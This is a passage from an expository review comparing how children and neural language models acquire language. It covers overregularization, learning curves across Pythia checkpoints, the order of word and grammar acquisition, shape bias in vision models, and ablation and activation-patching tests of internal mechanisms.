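About one in eight of the curves for Bunzeck and Zarrieß's small models, which are close in size to those of Haga and colleagues, were U-shaped. At that rate, one U-shaped curve among eight classes of verbs is about what a researcher should expect even if the past tense isn't special. The comparison is rough, because the tests and the training differ. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also count curves that start at only a medium level as U-shaped, so some of their U-shaped curves may involve no early mastery.

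Larger Pythia models had few U-shaped curves, and most of their curves rose quickly and then levelled off. That could mean that larger models learn more smoothly, but they also read far more text between checkpoints, so short dips are easier to miss.

BLiMP includes tests of irregular verbs, but they contrast two real forms, as in "Aaron broke the unicycle" and "Aaron broken the unicycle". Even a U-shaped curve on these tests wouldn't show overregularization, because they don't include forms like "breaked". *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) used BLiMP's irregular verbs among other sets, so its test couldn't detect overregularization either. It saved models of 35 to 130 million parameters every 100 steps. On pairs held back from its main comparison, accuracy rose gradually, passing successively higher thresholds at steps 500, 600, 800 and 1,400, but didn't reach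 the highest one within 2,000 steps.

Averaging hides much of this variety. Bunzeck and Zarrieß found sets within the same area of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, whose curves were nearly mirror images, so their average would look flat.

### A reversal that the average hides

The best-documented case of language models going from right to wrong and back also involves subject-verb agreement. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested all ten seeds of Pythia at each of the five smaller sizes. They used sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb, such as those beginning "The athlete near the bikes", and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the singular and plural verb.

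Average accuracy mostly rose, with little improvement before steps 256 to 512, but accuracy in the separate conditions followed a different course. At first, the models nearly always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", whatever the subject, so they were right about "The athlete near the bikes is" and wrong about plural subjects. Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to favour the verb that agreed with the nearest noun. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects next to plural nouns, but fell sharply on "The athlete near the bikes" because the models now matched the verb to "bikes". Later in training, accuracy improved in every condition.

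In many runs, the models got the same sentences right, then wrong, then right again, without any planned change in the training text. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models rely first on how common each verb form is, then on the preceding word, and then on longer stretches of text. The losses and gains largely cancelled out in the average.

The early success required no grammar, since the models chose "is" for the athlete only because they chose it for every subject. An early preference for "went" could arise in the same way, and "goed" could then appear when the model starts to use neighboring parts of words. The model's learning curve would then resemble a child's, even though the model had no early knowledge of the past tense.

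Tokenization affected the results here too. Michaelov and Arnett scored verbs like "admires", which Pythia splits into two tokens, separately from verbs whose singular and plural forms are each one token. The split verbs followed the same sequence, but generally later, and their accuracy dropped less. A past-tense study that mixed the two kinds of verb would merge two dips in accuracy into one or miss both. Results also varied between verbs and seeds. For "observe", the preference for singular or plural sometimes flipped briefly at step 512, but this change appears at only one checkpoint.

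### Larger models

The October 2026 study by Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tracked word forms during the training of much larger models, including Pythia with 12 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 billion. In Pythia, the preference for correct forms started early, grew quickly until somewhere between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and then levelled off. By the end of training, the models favoured the correct form by a factor of about 30 to 35.

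Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used only 32 prompts, covering verbs, nouns and pronouns, and every wrong answer is a real English word. For example, the test pairs "The book is written" with "The book is wrote", and "mice" with "mouse". No prompt includes "writed" or "mouses" as an option, so the smooth curves are not evidence that large models skip overregularization. For Pythia, the researchers also used 27 of the 154 checkpoints, with none between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

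They use the term U-shaped learning for a pattern across model sizes. After "Smiles indicate", Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters favoured "happiness" over "happy", the one with 6.9 billion did not, and the one with 12 billion did. These are four different models at the end of training, so the results do not show a single model learning the correct form, losing it and recovering it.

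BabyLM's standard evaluation now compares models' preferences for past tenses of invented verbs with people's. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of practically zero for a model with 135 million parameters, trained on 10 million words of conversation between children and adults. They tested a finished model, so the result doesn't show how its preferences changed during training. BabyLM entrants have to submit their checkpoints, so anyone could run the same test at different points in training.

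Wang and colleagues come closest in method. They trained models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation with children, using five seeds, and scored errors like "Tommy laughed Mary" every 50 steps. They then retrained the models without sentences like "Tommy made Mary laugh", which many linguists think teach children to avoid the error. If so, removing them should make the error more likely. Removing them for one verb at a time made the error less likely, while removing them for all verbs had the expected effect, but weakly.

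A past-tense version would remove "went" from the training text and measure whether "goed" becomes more probable. This would directly test whether the correct form suppresses the error. Wang and colleagues stripped the endings from every verb before training their main models, so those models can't be used for this test.

No published study seems to have scored pairs like "ate" and "eated" across the checkpoints of Pythia, Olmo 3 or any larger model. It is still unknown whether models with more than about 30 million parameters overregularize during training, although the checkpoints needed to find out are free to download.

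## Comparing the order in which children and models learn

A dip on irregular verbs is a single feature of learning that many learners can produce. The order in which a learner acquires a long list of words or constructions gives many more points at which a child and a model could differ. Three items can be learned in only six orders, while ten can be learned in more than 3.6 million, so a match across a long list is unlikely to be due to chance. The match could still have a mundane cause, such as both learners acquiring common items first.

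### Two clocks

Researchers usually compare the rank order in which children and models learn things, because a child's age in months can't be converted at a fixed rate into a model's training steps or tokens. In the invented example below, a word's age of acquisition is the month by which half of children say it, or the training step at which the model passes some threshold for having learned it.

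| Word | Children (months) | Model (steps) | Children's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 13 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 14 | 5,000 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| water | 16 | 2,500 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| spoon | 19 | 9,000 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| chair | 21 | 4,000 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks and *n* is the number of words. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. With only five words, 27 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high, so this match could easily be due to chance.

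Even with hundreds of words, the correlation needs a baseline. Suppose that the same five words, from most to least common, are "water", "ball", "dog", "chair" and "spoon". That order correlates with the children's at 0.6 and with the model's at 0.8. A partial correlation estimates what the child and the model still share once frequency is taken out:

(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

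Almost nothing is left. Frequency should be measured in each learner's own input, meaning speech to children for the child and training text for the model.

Sentence length is another possible baseline, because long sentences might be harder for both children and models. Length seems to matter less for grammar. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues found that neither the length of the test sentences nor the depth of their grammatical structure predicted well which tests were hard for a small GPT-2 model.

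Ranks don't show how much time passes between learning one item and the next. To compare models that learn at different speeds, Choshen and colleagues matched checkpoints by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. At matched perplexity, the grammar scores of two sizes of GPT-2 correlated above 0.9 throughout training. Children have no perplexity score, so comparing them with models requires ranks, milestones or brain recordings.

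### What counts as learned

The threshold for "learned" can change the order. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) describes the strictest common standard for children, which the psychologist Roger Brown set in 1973. Under this standard, a child has acquired a form once they use it correctly in at least 90 per cent of the places where adult grammar requires it. By that kind of evidence, children learn the English plural by age two. Children don't pass the wug test reliably until first grade, so by that test they appear to learn the same rule about four years later.

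A threshold can also mislead when it is set relative to a model's final accuracy. If a test counts as learned once the model reaches 90 per cent of its final accuracy on it, the threshold is 85.5 per cent for a test where the model ends at 95 per cent correct, but only 54 per cent for one where it ends at 60 per cent. A model guessing between two sentences could reach 54 per cent by chance. The test that the model never mastered then appears to have been learned first.

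One remedy is to use several thresholds. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports a model's age of acquisition for words at a single threshold and as an average over ten thresholds, which range from 50 to 95 per cent of the way to the model's best performance.

### Three stages of grammar

The main comparison for grammar is *Language acquisition*, in which Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 GPT-2 models on Wikipedia articles and gave each one 96 minimal-pair tests throughout training. By the end, all the models scored above chance on 64 of the tests.

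For each model, Evanson and colleagues ranked those 64 tests by how soon the model reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy. The rankings of two models correlated at 0.743 on average. When the researchers shuffled the ranks 1,000 times, they never got a correlation that high. The order is therefore stable from one GPT-2 run to another, at least when the design and the training text stay the same.

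The models learned the skills in parallel. Within the first 300 training steps, their scores were already improving on 95 per cent of the tests, including those they mastered last. Learning that overlaps like this can look like a series of separate stages when a skill counts as learned only once its score passes a threshold. The same could be true of children, whom researchers can test far less often.

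The data on children came from Naama Friedmann and colleagues, who looked for 11 kinds of structure in recordings of 54 young Hebrew speakers and grouped the structures into three stages. Evanson and colleagues could match only one structure from each stage with a test for models: simple sentences, questions with words like "what", and relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw". Of the 48 models, 46 learned the three in the same order as the children.

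Evanson and colleagues calculate that the chance of 46 of the 48 runs matching children's order by luck is less than 1 in 10³⁵. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they share a design and a training text, and they tend to learn everything in the same order. Even if GPT-2's order had nothing to do with children's, it would have a one in six chance of matching on three items, and if it did, most of the 48 runs would match. The 46 matching runs are therefore strong evidence that GPT-2 learns in a consistent order, but only weak evidence that it learns like children.

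The match may also depend on the threshold for counting a test as learned, which was accuracy above 55 per cent in this comparison. Under the 90 per cent rule, agreement in simple sentences was one of the last tests the models learned, although simple sentences are the children's first stage.

The comparison also measures different abilities in children and models. A child who says "the boy that I saw" has built a relative clause, whereas the models only had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. When the nearest noun differed in number from the subject, the models did no better than chance on relative clauses. They barely reached chance on sentences like "The cat of the ladies is hungry", which stood in for the second stage in this check. Their success on sentences where the nearest noun had the same number as the subject probably came from matching the verb to that noun, as the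 Pythia models did early in training.

The study counted a structure as learned if it appeared at all in a child's speech sample, which averaged 151 utterances. Suppose a child has mastered relative clauses but uses one in every 200 utterances. The chance that a sample of 151 contains none is 0.995¹⁵¹, or 47 per cent. Rare structures will therefore seem to be learned late even in children who already know them, and they may seem to be learned late in models because the training text contains few examples. Evanson and colleagues accept that they cannot separate frequency from difficulty. The obvious next step would be to count how often each structure occurs in the speech children hear and in the models' training text.

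Word frequency also affects the tests. Choshen and colleagues ran BLiMP's 67 sets on a program that uses only how common each word is. It got seven sets entirely right and eight entirely wrong. Their small GPT-2 model did well from the start on six of the eight sets where this program did best. In one set, always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself" gives a perfect score, and GPT-2 started well on it, then got worse. Success at an early checkpoint on a test that word frequency can solve is not evidence that the model has learned the grammar.

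The same study compared the model's difficulties with those of adult judges. The correlation rose during training but stayed below 0.5, whereas the correlation with other fully trained language models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The models' shared order is therefore more typical of language models than of people. Because the judges were adults, this comparison is not direct evidence of the order in which children learn.

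### Grammar from a child-sized amount of text

The models' input might explain some of this difference from people. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, reviewed published models trained on no more than 100 million words. The best BLiMP score was 81 per cent for a model trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent for one trained on 100 million. Individual adults score roughly 90 per cent. On constructions that linguists consider especially hard to learn from speech alone, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent.

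Training models on speech to children instead of ordinary text had no consistent effect. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. But models did better on the harder constructions when trained on a mixture containing a lot of speech. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models compute differently, because a good model of the child should be affected by the conditions in which children learn.

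The scores are not enough to support that conclusion, because they all come from finished models and so show how far each model got, not the order in which it learned. A learner with a child's mechanism might also fall short if it only had transcripts, without sights, gestures or anyone to talk to. Researchers also haven't settled how much speech addressed to children matters to their learning. Bazin and colleagues cite research on Tsimane children, who hear very little of it. Still, the review undermines the hope that child-like text alone will make a model learn like a child.

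The quantities of language are also not quite comparable, because many of these models are trained on their text up to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. The type of language can differ too. Only about 19 per cent of the training text for one winning BabyLM entry came from speech.

### Which words come first

Words allow a larger comparison than grammar, because parents can report which ones their child says. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, used a standard checklist for parents and took 611 of its words. A word's age of acquisition in children is the age at which half of them say it. For models, the procedure has four steps:

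1. Collect up to 512 passages containing the word from text that the model has not trained on.
2. At each of about 200 checkpoints, calculate the word's average surprisal in those passages.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the results.
4. Find the training step at which the curve crosses the halfway point between random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model ever reaches for that word.

For the word "for", random guessing gives a surprisal of 14.9 bits, and one model's best was 4.4 bits. The halfway point is 9.65 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" makes up nearly 1 per cent of English text, so a model that has learned only the word's frequency will give it a probability of about 1 in 100 everywhere. That is enough to pass the halfway point and count as having learned the word.

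Chang and Bergen trained four models, two transformers and two of an older recurrent design, on books and Wikipedia. They then used regression to test which features of a word predicted when children and each model learned it.

| Feature of the word | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Occurs in longer sentences | Later | Later in three of the four |
| More letters | Later | Earlier |
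| More concrete | Earlier | No effect |
| Type of word | Nouns first, words like "if" and "which" last | In two of the four, verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words |

Frequency alone accounts for 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in when the models learn different words, but about 1 per cent in children. The figure for children understates the role of frequency, because they learn some very common words, such as "if", late. Once the regression includes the type of word and the other features, frequency does predict when children learn words. But all five features together explain only 43 per cent of the variation in children.

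Children begin with words like "ball", "mommy" and "woof", while the models begin with "the", "and" and "of". "Yum" is among the first words children learn and among the last the models learn.

Chang and Bergen attribute much of the gap to experience that models lack. A child can see and hold a ball, and an adult may be pointing at it. Since concreteness had no effect in the models, the way concrete words are used in text doesn't seem to explain why children learn them early. Word length may have the opposite effect in models because short words have more meanings, which would make them harder to predict. Children also have to pronounce words, and short ones are easier to say.

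Part of the gap must come from how learning was measured. A child who says "yum" is using the word for a purpose, while the model's score only reflects how well it predicts the word in someone else's sentence. All four models at first predicted words mainly by overall frequency, and only later began to use the preceding word. Common words were bound to come first, because a model could reach the threshold for them by knowing their frequency alone. A better threshold might count a word as learned only once the model predicts it better than it could from frequency alone.

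Comparing the order of learning requires checkpoints from training, because a word's lowest surprisal in the finished model doesn't reliably show when the model learned it. The two correlate at about 0.9, but the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46 after Chang and Bergen removed the effect of word frequency.

A word's age of acquisition also averages over many passages, which hides many small gains and losses. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen saved 222 checkpoints from each of five runs and tracked the models' predictions for a million individual tokens in context. The overall error fell smoothly, but predictions for individual tokens often became suddenly better or worse, at similar points in different runs. The models learned common tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them.

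### Words after controlling for frequency

Training on books and Wikipedia might explain why Chang and Bergen's models were so unlike children. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) removed that difference by training models on transcripts of what individual children heard. The recordings came from cameras worn at home by children aged six months to three years in twenty English-speaking families. The transcripts totaled about 2.8 million tokens, including 725,000 from the family with the most data.

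Children tended to say a word earlier if the models gave it a higher probability. But when Feng and colleagues used those probabilities to predict the age at which children say each word, none of the regressions did better than one that used plain word frequency. This was true for models trained on data from single families, from all 20 families together and from a larger collection of conversations with children. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models' probabilities partly repeat the frequency information and add noise.

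Feng and colleagues pooled the families' checklists to get one age of acquisition for each word, so they did not test whether a model trained on one child's input predicts the words that child learns. They also measured the final probabilities of fully trained models, not the order in which the models learned.

*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, supports the same conclusion. It used 225 nouns, which avoids the problem of words like "if" that are common but learned late. Children tended to learn a noun later if it was less predictable to three fully trained language models, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.31. But once the regression included frequency and word length, none of the models' surprisal measures improved its predictions of when children learn a noun.

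The BabyLM contest uses checkpoints for its age-of-acquisition score, which compares the order in which a submitted model learned words with the order in which children learn them. Padovani and colleagues trace the score to Chang and Bergen's method. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the score is an ordinary correlation, but it is set to zero if fewer than three words give a usable curve or if the correlation is not significant at *p* = 0.1. With 500 words, the significance test would exclude any correlation weaker than about 0.07. A zero can therefore mean a weak match, no match or too little data.

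Scores so far are very low. Yang and colleagues list ten leading entries from 8 September 2026, all trained on at most 10 million words of text. The public table averages the score for word-learning order with a score for how well a model's surprisal predicts people's reading behaviour. The best average was 4.10 out of 100. Even if that entry had scored zero on reading, its correlation with the order in which children learn words would be only about 0.08. Another entry averaged −3.72. The reading score can't be negative, because adding a model's surprisal to a regression can't reduce the variation it explains, so that entry's word-learning order must have had a slight negative correlation with children's.

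Apart from the effect of word frequency, these results give little evidence that language models and children learn words in the same order. If the two share something about how they learn words, ranking the words by when each is learned does not show it. A better test might compare words matched for frequency, because frequency could not explain any remaining agreement.

### Pictures and mistakes

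Models that handle both pictures and text can take tests much closer to the ones children take. Researchers can also compare children's and models' wrong answers, which carry more information than when a learner gets something right.

*DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used 32 training checkpoints of OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. In one task, a person hears a word such as "swordfish" and picks one of four pictures, some closer to the right answer than others. The researchers compared the spread of the model's choices at each checkpoint with that of each age group, using answers from 1,780 people aged three and up. Early checkpoints were closest to younger children, and later ones were closest to older children and adults.

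This is one of the few results in which a model's training follows human development across several ages. Accuracy may explain part of the match, since both young children and early checkpoints make many mistakes. Among the finished models in the same study, the more accurate ones also gave more human-like answers. A useful control would be an artificial learner that is as accurate as each checkpoint but chooses its wrong answers at random. If the real checkpoints match children better than this learner does, their mistakes also resemble children's.

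Other tasks in DevBench gave different results. OpenCLIP's judgments of how similar objects are became less like adults' judgments during training. On a task based on where 73 infants looked, an untrained OpenCLIP model had a correlation of 0.246 with the infants, almost as high as the correlation between two groups of the infants (0.251) and far higher than the fully trained model's (0.031). An untrained network has learned nothing about objects, so its score probably reflects simple visual properties of the pictures. Every such comparison should therefore include the untrained model.

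*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) has far more data on children but no checkpoints. It compares finished models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tasks, including vocabulary, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Larger models were more similar to children in which tasks were hard for them. Within a task, agreement on individual questions was mostly small. Children did relatively better on addition and models on fractions.

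In mathematics, sentence understanding and questions about beliefs, the smallest models' errors were closest to those of lower-ability children, who were often younger, and larger models' errors were closer to those of higher-ability children. There was no such regular trend in vocabulary or reasoning about patterns. Model size is not equivalent to age, because a small model that has finished training is no longer learning. It may have stopped at a level that a large model passes through during training, or it may have learned in a different order.

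Checkpoints would settle this, but the researchers knew of no developer that had released them for a prominent family of models that answer questions about pictures. Two of the finished models, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also answered every mathematics question in the item analysis correctly, so their results showed no differences in difficulty between questions to compare with the children's.

### Shape and texture

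Vision research has also found a well-known difference between children and networks, which is that children rely more on shape to recognise objects. If a picture of a cat is given the skin of an elephant, a person will usually still call it a cat. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested pictures like this as part of a study of 146 children aged 4 to 15. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the child then pointed to one of 16 icons. Children aged four to six went by shape in 88 per cent of their choices, compared with 8 to 57 per cent for the networks.

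The test is similar but not identical to the one psychologists used to discover children's preference for shape. In the original, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name and asks which of two other objects also has that name. One has the same shape as the first object, and the other shares a different feature, such as texture. In 2022, Alexa Tartaglini, Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake made the pictures and procedure more like the original, and a wide range of networks then preferred shape.

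Both results can be right. Huber's networks had to assign each picture to a familiar category, and their training may have made texture a good shortcut for that. The adapted test instead measures which pictures a network treats as similar. A network could represent shape well and still rely on texture to categorize pictures, so a preference for texture on one task may not hold on another.

The claim also no longer holds for all networks. In 2023, researchers at Google reported that an image model with 22 billion parameters relied on shape about 87 per cent of the time on the naming test, close to the figure for Huber and colleagues' youngest children. The model had trained on some four billion images, far more than a young child could have seen. Children and models still differ, but more in how much experience they need to develop a preference for shape than in whether they can develop one.

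None of these studies compares the order of learning. Children start to extend names by shape within their first two years, when they are younger than any child Huber and colleagues tested, and the networks had all finished training. A developmental comparison would give both the naming and matching tests to toddlers and to checkpoints saved during a network's training, and check whether the preference for shape appears at about the same vocabulary size in each.

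## Testing the mechanism inside the network

If a model makes the same errors as children and learns in the same order, that narrows down how it might form past tenses, but usually more than one method remains possible. Researchers can test a proposed method further by changing only one internal part of the model and seeing whether the predicted errors follow, which they largely can't do with a child.

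Learning curves often suggest an explanation that only a test inside the network can settle. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model on BabyLM's 100 million words. On 24 of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences early in training and still did at the end. They suspect that on some of these sets the model relies on which words often occur side by side. Removing the parts of the network that carry information about the preceding word might show whether they are right.

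### Removing a part

Transformers such as GPT-2 and Pythia process text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. Attention heads update this list with information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward networks transform the information at each token separately. Researchers write head 5 in layer 7 as head 7.5.

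Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one kind of information from the activations. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes identified the inflection of English words, such as past or plural, with 91 to 98 per cent accuracy across the layers of models including GPT-2 and Pythia. But a model could carry that information without using it to choose between "went" and "goed". Similarly, Corkery and colleagues found that one of their past-tense networks produced the irregular form "stup" for the invented verb "stip", even though its internal state for "stip" lay among those for regular verbs.

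Removing a part, or ablation, tests whether the model depends on it:

1. Give the intact model prompts such as "Now I go. Yesterday I also" and record the probabilities of "went" and "goed".
2. Run the same prompts with one head's output replaced by zeros, or by its average over many other sentences.
3. Do the same with randomly chosen heads, to see how much damage any removal causes.
4. Test something unrelated, such as naming capital cities, to check that the model still works in general.

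A large, specific effect is good evidence that the head contributes. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another head may perform the same function.

### Copying an activation

Activation patching is more precise than destroying a part's activation, because it replaces the activation with one from another prompt. The two prompts should differ in one respect. For example, "Now I go. Yesterday I also" calls for "went", while "Yesterday I went. Now I also" calls for "go". The researcher runs the second prompt and saves its activations, then runs the first prompt with one saved activation copied in. If the model now leans towards "go", that activation carries information about tense that the model uses. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that adds noise to the key words, then restores one activation at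 a time from the run without noise.

A common score is the change in the log odds:

score = ln(P("went") / P("go")) before copying − ln(P("went") / P("go")) after copying

Suppose the odds in favour of "went" are 10 to 1 before copying and 1 to 1 after. The score is ln 10, or 2.3. If the second prompt on its own gives odds of 1 to 10, copying every activation would score ln 100, or 4.6, so this activation accounts for half of the difference.

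The maximum score affects comparisons between checkpoints. An early checkpoint that gives odds of only 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 on the two prompts can't score above ln 4, or about 1.4, by this kind of copying. The score may therefore rise during training only because the model has begun to distinguish the prompts. Dividing each score by its maximum would correct for this.

### Repeating the test through training

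Running the same intervention on successive checkpoints shows when a part of the network begins to matter. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested attention heads that help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. From about step 1,000, removing these heads did clearly more damage than removing comparison heads. In the smallest model, removing head 3.1 hurt performance earlier in training, while removing head 3.2 hurt it later.

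The same ability can depend on different parts of the network at different points in training. A model might prefer "went" both early and late in training but through different mechanisms, and a researcher who examined only the final checkpoint would miss the change.

Two models can also develop the parts of a mechanism in a similar order but at different times. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how two OLMo 2 models use labelled examples in a prompt. Both could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. When no label was repeated, the larger model mostly held back by 42 billion training tokens, but the smaller one learned to do so only between 315 and 839 billion. The larger model learned to choose a label by category last, and the smaller one never learned to.

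Researchers should confirm that a checkpoint can do a task before looking for the mechanism behind it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how consistently the same components mattered across examples of a task. In a small OLMo 2 model, consistency peaked at 44 to 67 per cent, depending on the task, in the first 32 billion tokens of training, and later fell to 26 per cent or less. One of the tasks was addition, and the model still got only 2 per cent of the sums right just before the last stage of training. The components that consistently mattered early in training were therefore not a mechanism for adding correctly.

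Researchers can copy activations from one checkpoint into another, which has no equivalent in children. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports copying activations between two checkpoints on arithmetic problems that differed in whether a 1 was carried. The results were weak. The copied activations favoured the predicted digit in 42.2 per cent of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer.

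### Evidence from brain damage

Dual-route accounts predict that damage to some parts should harm regular verbs and damage to others should harm irregular ones. Ullman, Corkin and colleagues (1997), in *A neural dissociation within language*, argued for this from patients, including people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They linked irregular forms to the memory system that stores words and facts, and "-ed" to the system that also handles skills. Two patients became the best-known evidence:

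| Patient | Type of aphasia | Regular verbs correct | Irregular verbs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCL | Non-fluent | 20% | 69% |
| JLU | Fluent | 90% | 63% |

A difference in difficulty alone can't explain the two patients' opposite patterns, which are called a double dissociation. It could have explained the results if both patients had done worse on irregular verbs.

The pattern is less clear in larger groups, so FCL may be an outlier. *Modeling the regular/irregular dissociation in non-fluent aphasia in a recurrent neural network* (Krauska and Feldman, 2022) discusses Yasmeen Faroqi-Shah's 2007 analysis of 66 people with non-fluent aphasia, who spoke seven languages. The dual-route account predicts that they would have more trouble with regular verbs, as FCL did. Instead, many German and Dutch speakers did well on regular verbs and varied on irregular ones, and some English speakers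 also did better on regular verbs.

Regular verbs can also be harder for reasons unrelated to rules. "Walked" ends in two consonants and "loaded" gains a syllable, so someone who has trouble producing sounds may drop the ending. McClelland and Patterson argued in 2002 that the evidence on how people learn, use and lose past tenses supports a single system.

Neither side can apply these results directly to childhood. *Problems with tense marking in children with specific language impairment* urges caution about drawing parallels between acquired disorders in adults and developmental disorders. Damage to an adult brain is more like removing part of a trained model than stopping its training early.

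### Damaging a network with one route

Krauska and Feldman tested whether a network without separate routes could lose one kind of verb more than the other. They used the network design and verb list from *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* and trained three networks, each on a different mix of verbs. They then set between 5 and 100 per cent of the connections to zero at random.

When irregular verbs made up 4.6 per cent of the examples, the damaged network did better on regular verbs. At 26 per cent, the natural proportion in English, it still mostly did better on regular verbs. It resembled FCL, doing better on irregular verbs at nearly every level of damage, only when they made up 95 per cent of the examples. In a second experiment, training concentrated on the verbs that the network found hardest to predict. This made the network with the natural mix perform about equally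 well on both kinds, roughly as the English speakers in Faroqi-Shah's analysis did.

These results show that unequal losses don't require two routes. They don't reproduce the double dissociation, because the opposite patterns came from networks with different training. FCL and JLU both spoke English, so a difference in what they had heard is unlikely to explain why one lost regular past tenses like "walked" and the other lost irregular ones like "went". Krauska and Feldman leave JLU's pattern to future work.

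Other single-system networks develop some specialisation as they learn. In *Broca's area and inflectional morphology*, Penke and Westermann (2006) found that damage throughout such a network selectively harmed irregular verbs, as in the German patients they were modelling. In *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, Westermann and Jones (2021) measured activity in different regions of a network and found differences that seemed to separate regular from irregular verbs. A combination of frequency, similarity to other verbs and complexity of sound caused these differences, and regularity itself played no causal role.

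A network can start with one learning procedure and still end up with parts that matter more for some verbs than others, which makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. This division would support a dual-route mechanism only if it separated regular from irregular verbs even when they were matched for frequency and sound.

### Past tenses inside a language model

The closest study of a language model is *The Same But Different* (2024). Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small model that handles English and Chinese, prompts like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also". Chinese verbs don't change for tense, so parts of the model that matter only in English may produce the past form.

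Removing heads 19.4 and 19.5 barely changed the rank of the correct past tense among the model's predictions, but moved the present tense up by 83 places on average. These heads seem to suppress "walk" when the sentence requires "walked". Three heads in layer 21 supply the verb itself. Removing them lowered the past form by 142 places and the present form by 221.

Removing the feed-forward networks in the last four layers had the clearest effect on the choice between the two forms. Accuracy in English fell from 97 to 47 per cent, about the same as guessing between "walk" and "walked". In Chinese, the share of prompts on which the correct verb was the top prediction fell only from 25 to 24 per cent. So the damage was fairly specific, although feed-forward networks in four layers are a large part of a model to remove at once.

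Zhang and colleagues' study can't test the dual-route prediction because it used only regular verbs. Every verb form was also a single token, so the model may have retrieved "walked" as a stored word, as it would "went", instead of adding "-ed" to "walk".

A direct test would add irregular verbs of similar frequency, regular verbs whose endings are separate tokens, and invented verbs. The dual-route account predicts that removing one part of the model should spare "went" but harm regular and invented verbs, and that removing another part should do the reverse. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* leaves open whether its past-tense network contains two separable paths, and no published study seems to have tested this in a language model.

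### How a small model learns filler-gap sentences

Researchers have also followed an internal mechanism for another kind of grammar through training on about as much text as a child would encounter in words. In "What did she read?", "what" stands for the thing read, but its usual place after "read" is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. "This book, she read" has a similar gap. Moving a phrase to the front in this way is called topicalization, and it is rare. Many linguists think that people handle both kinds of sentence with the same mechanism.

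In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Atrey Desai and Sathvik Nair tested this in BabyLM-100M at 19 checkpoints, from 1 million to 100 million words. They compared sentences such as "Who did the teacher like", which should end there, with matched sentences that have no filler, where a word like "him" should follow. Their method, distributed alignment search, copies only one feature of an activation:

1. Run both sentences and save the activations at the same layer and position.
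2. Search for a direction *a* along which changing the activation turns the prediction "him" into "?".
3. Change the sentence without a filler only along that direction: new activation = *h*(no filler) + *a**a*ᵀ(*h*(filler) − *h*(no filler)).
4. Apply the same direction to new sentences, including sentences of the other type.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (1, 2) without a filler and (4, 6) with one. If the direction covers only the first number, the swap changes only that number, and the new activation is (4, 2). Desai and Nair tried all 12 layers and six positions in the sentence and reported the highest score, measured as the change in log odds described above.

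On average, the effect was close to zero at 1 million words and about 3 at 10 million. It passed 8, which they count as strong, after about 50 million. The results at 100 million words were:

| Direction learned from | Tested on | Score | Odds change by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 | 39,000 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 | 18,000 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 | 2,500 |
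| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 | 500 |

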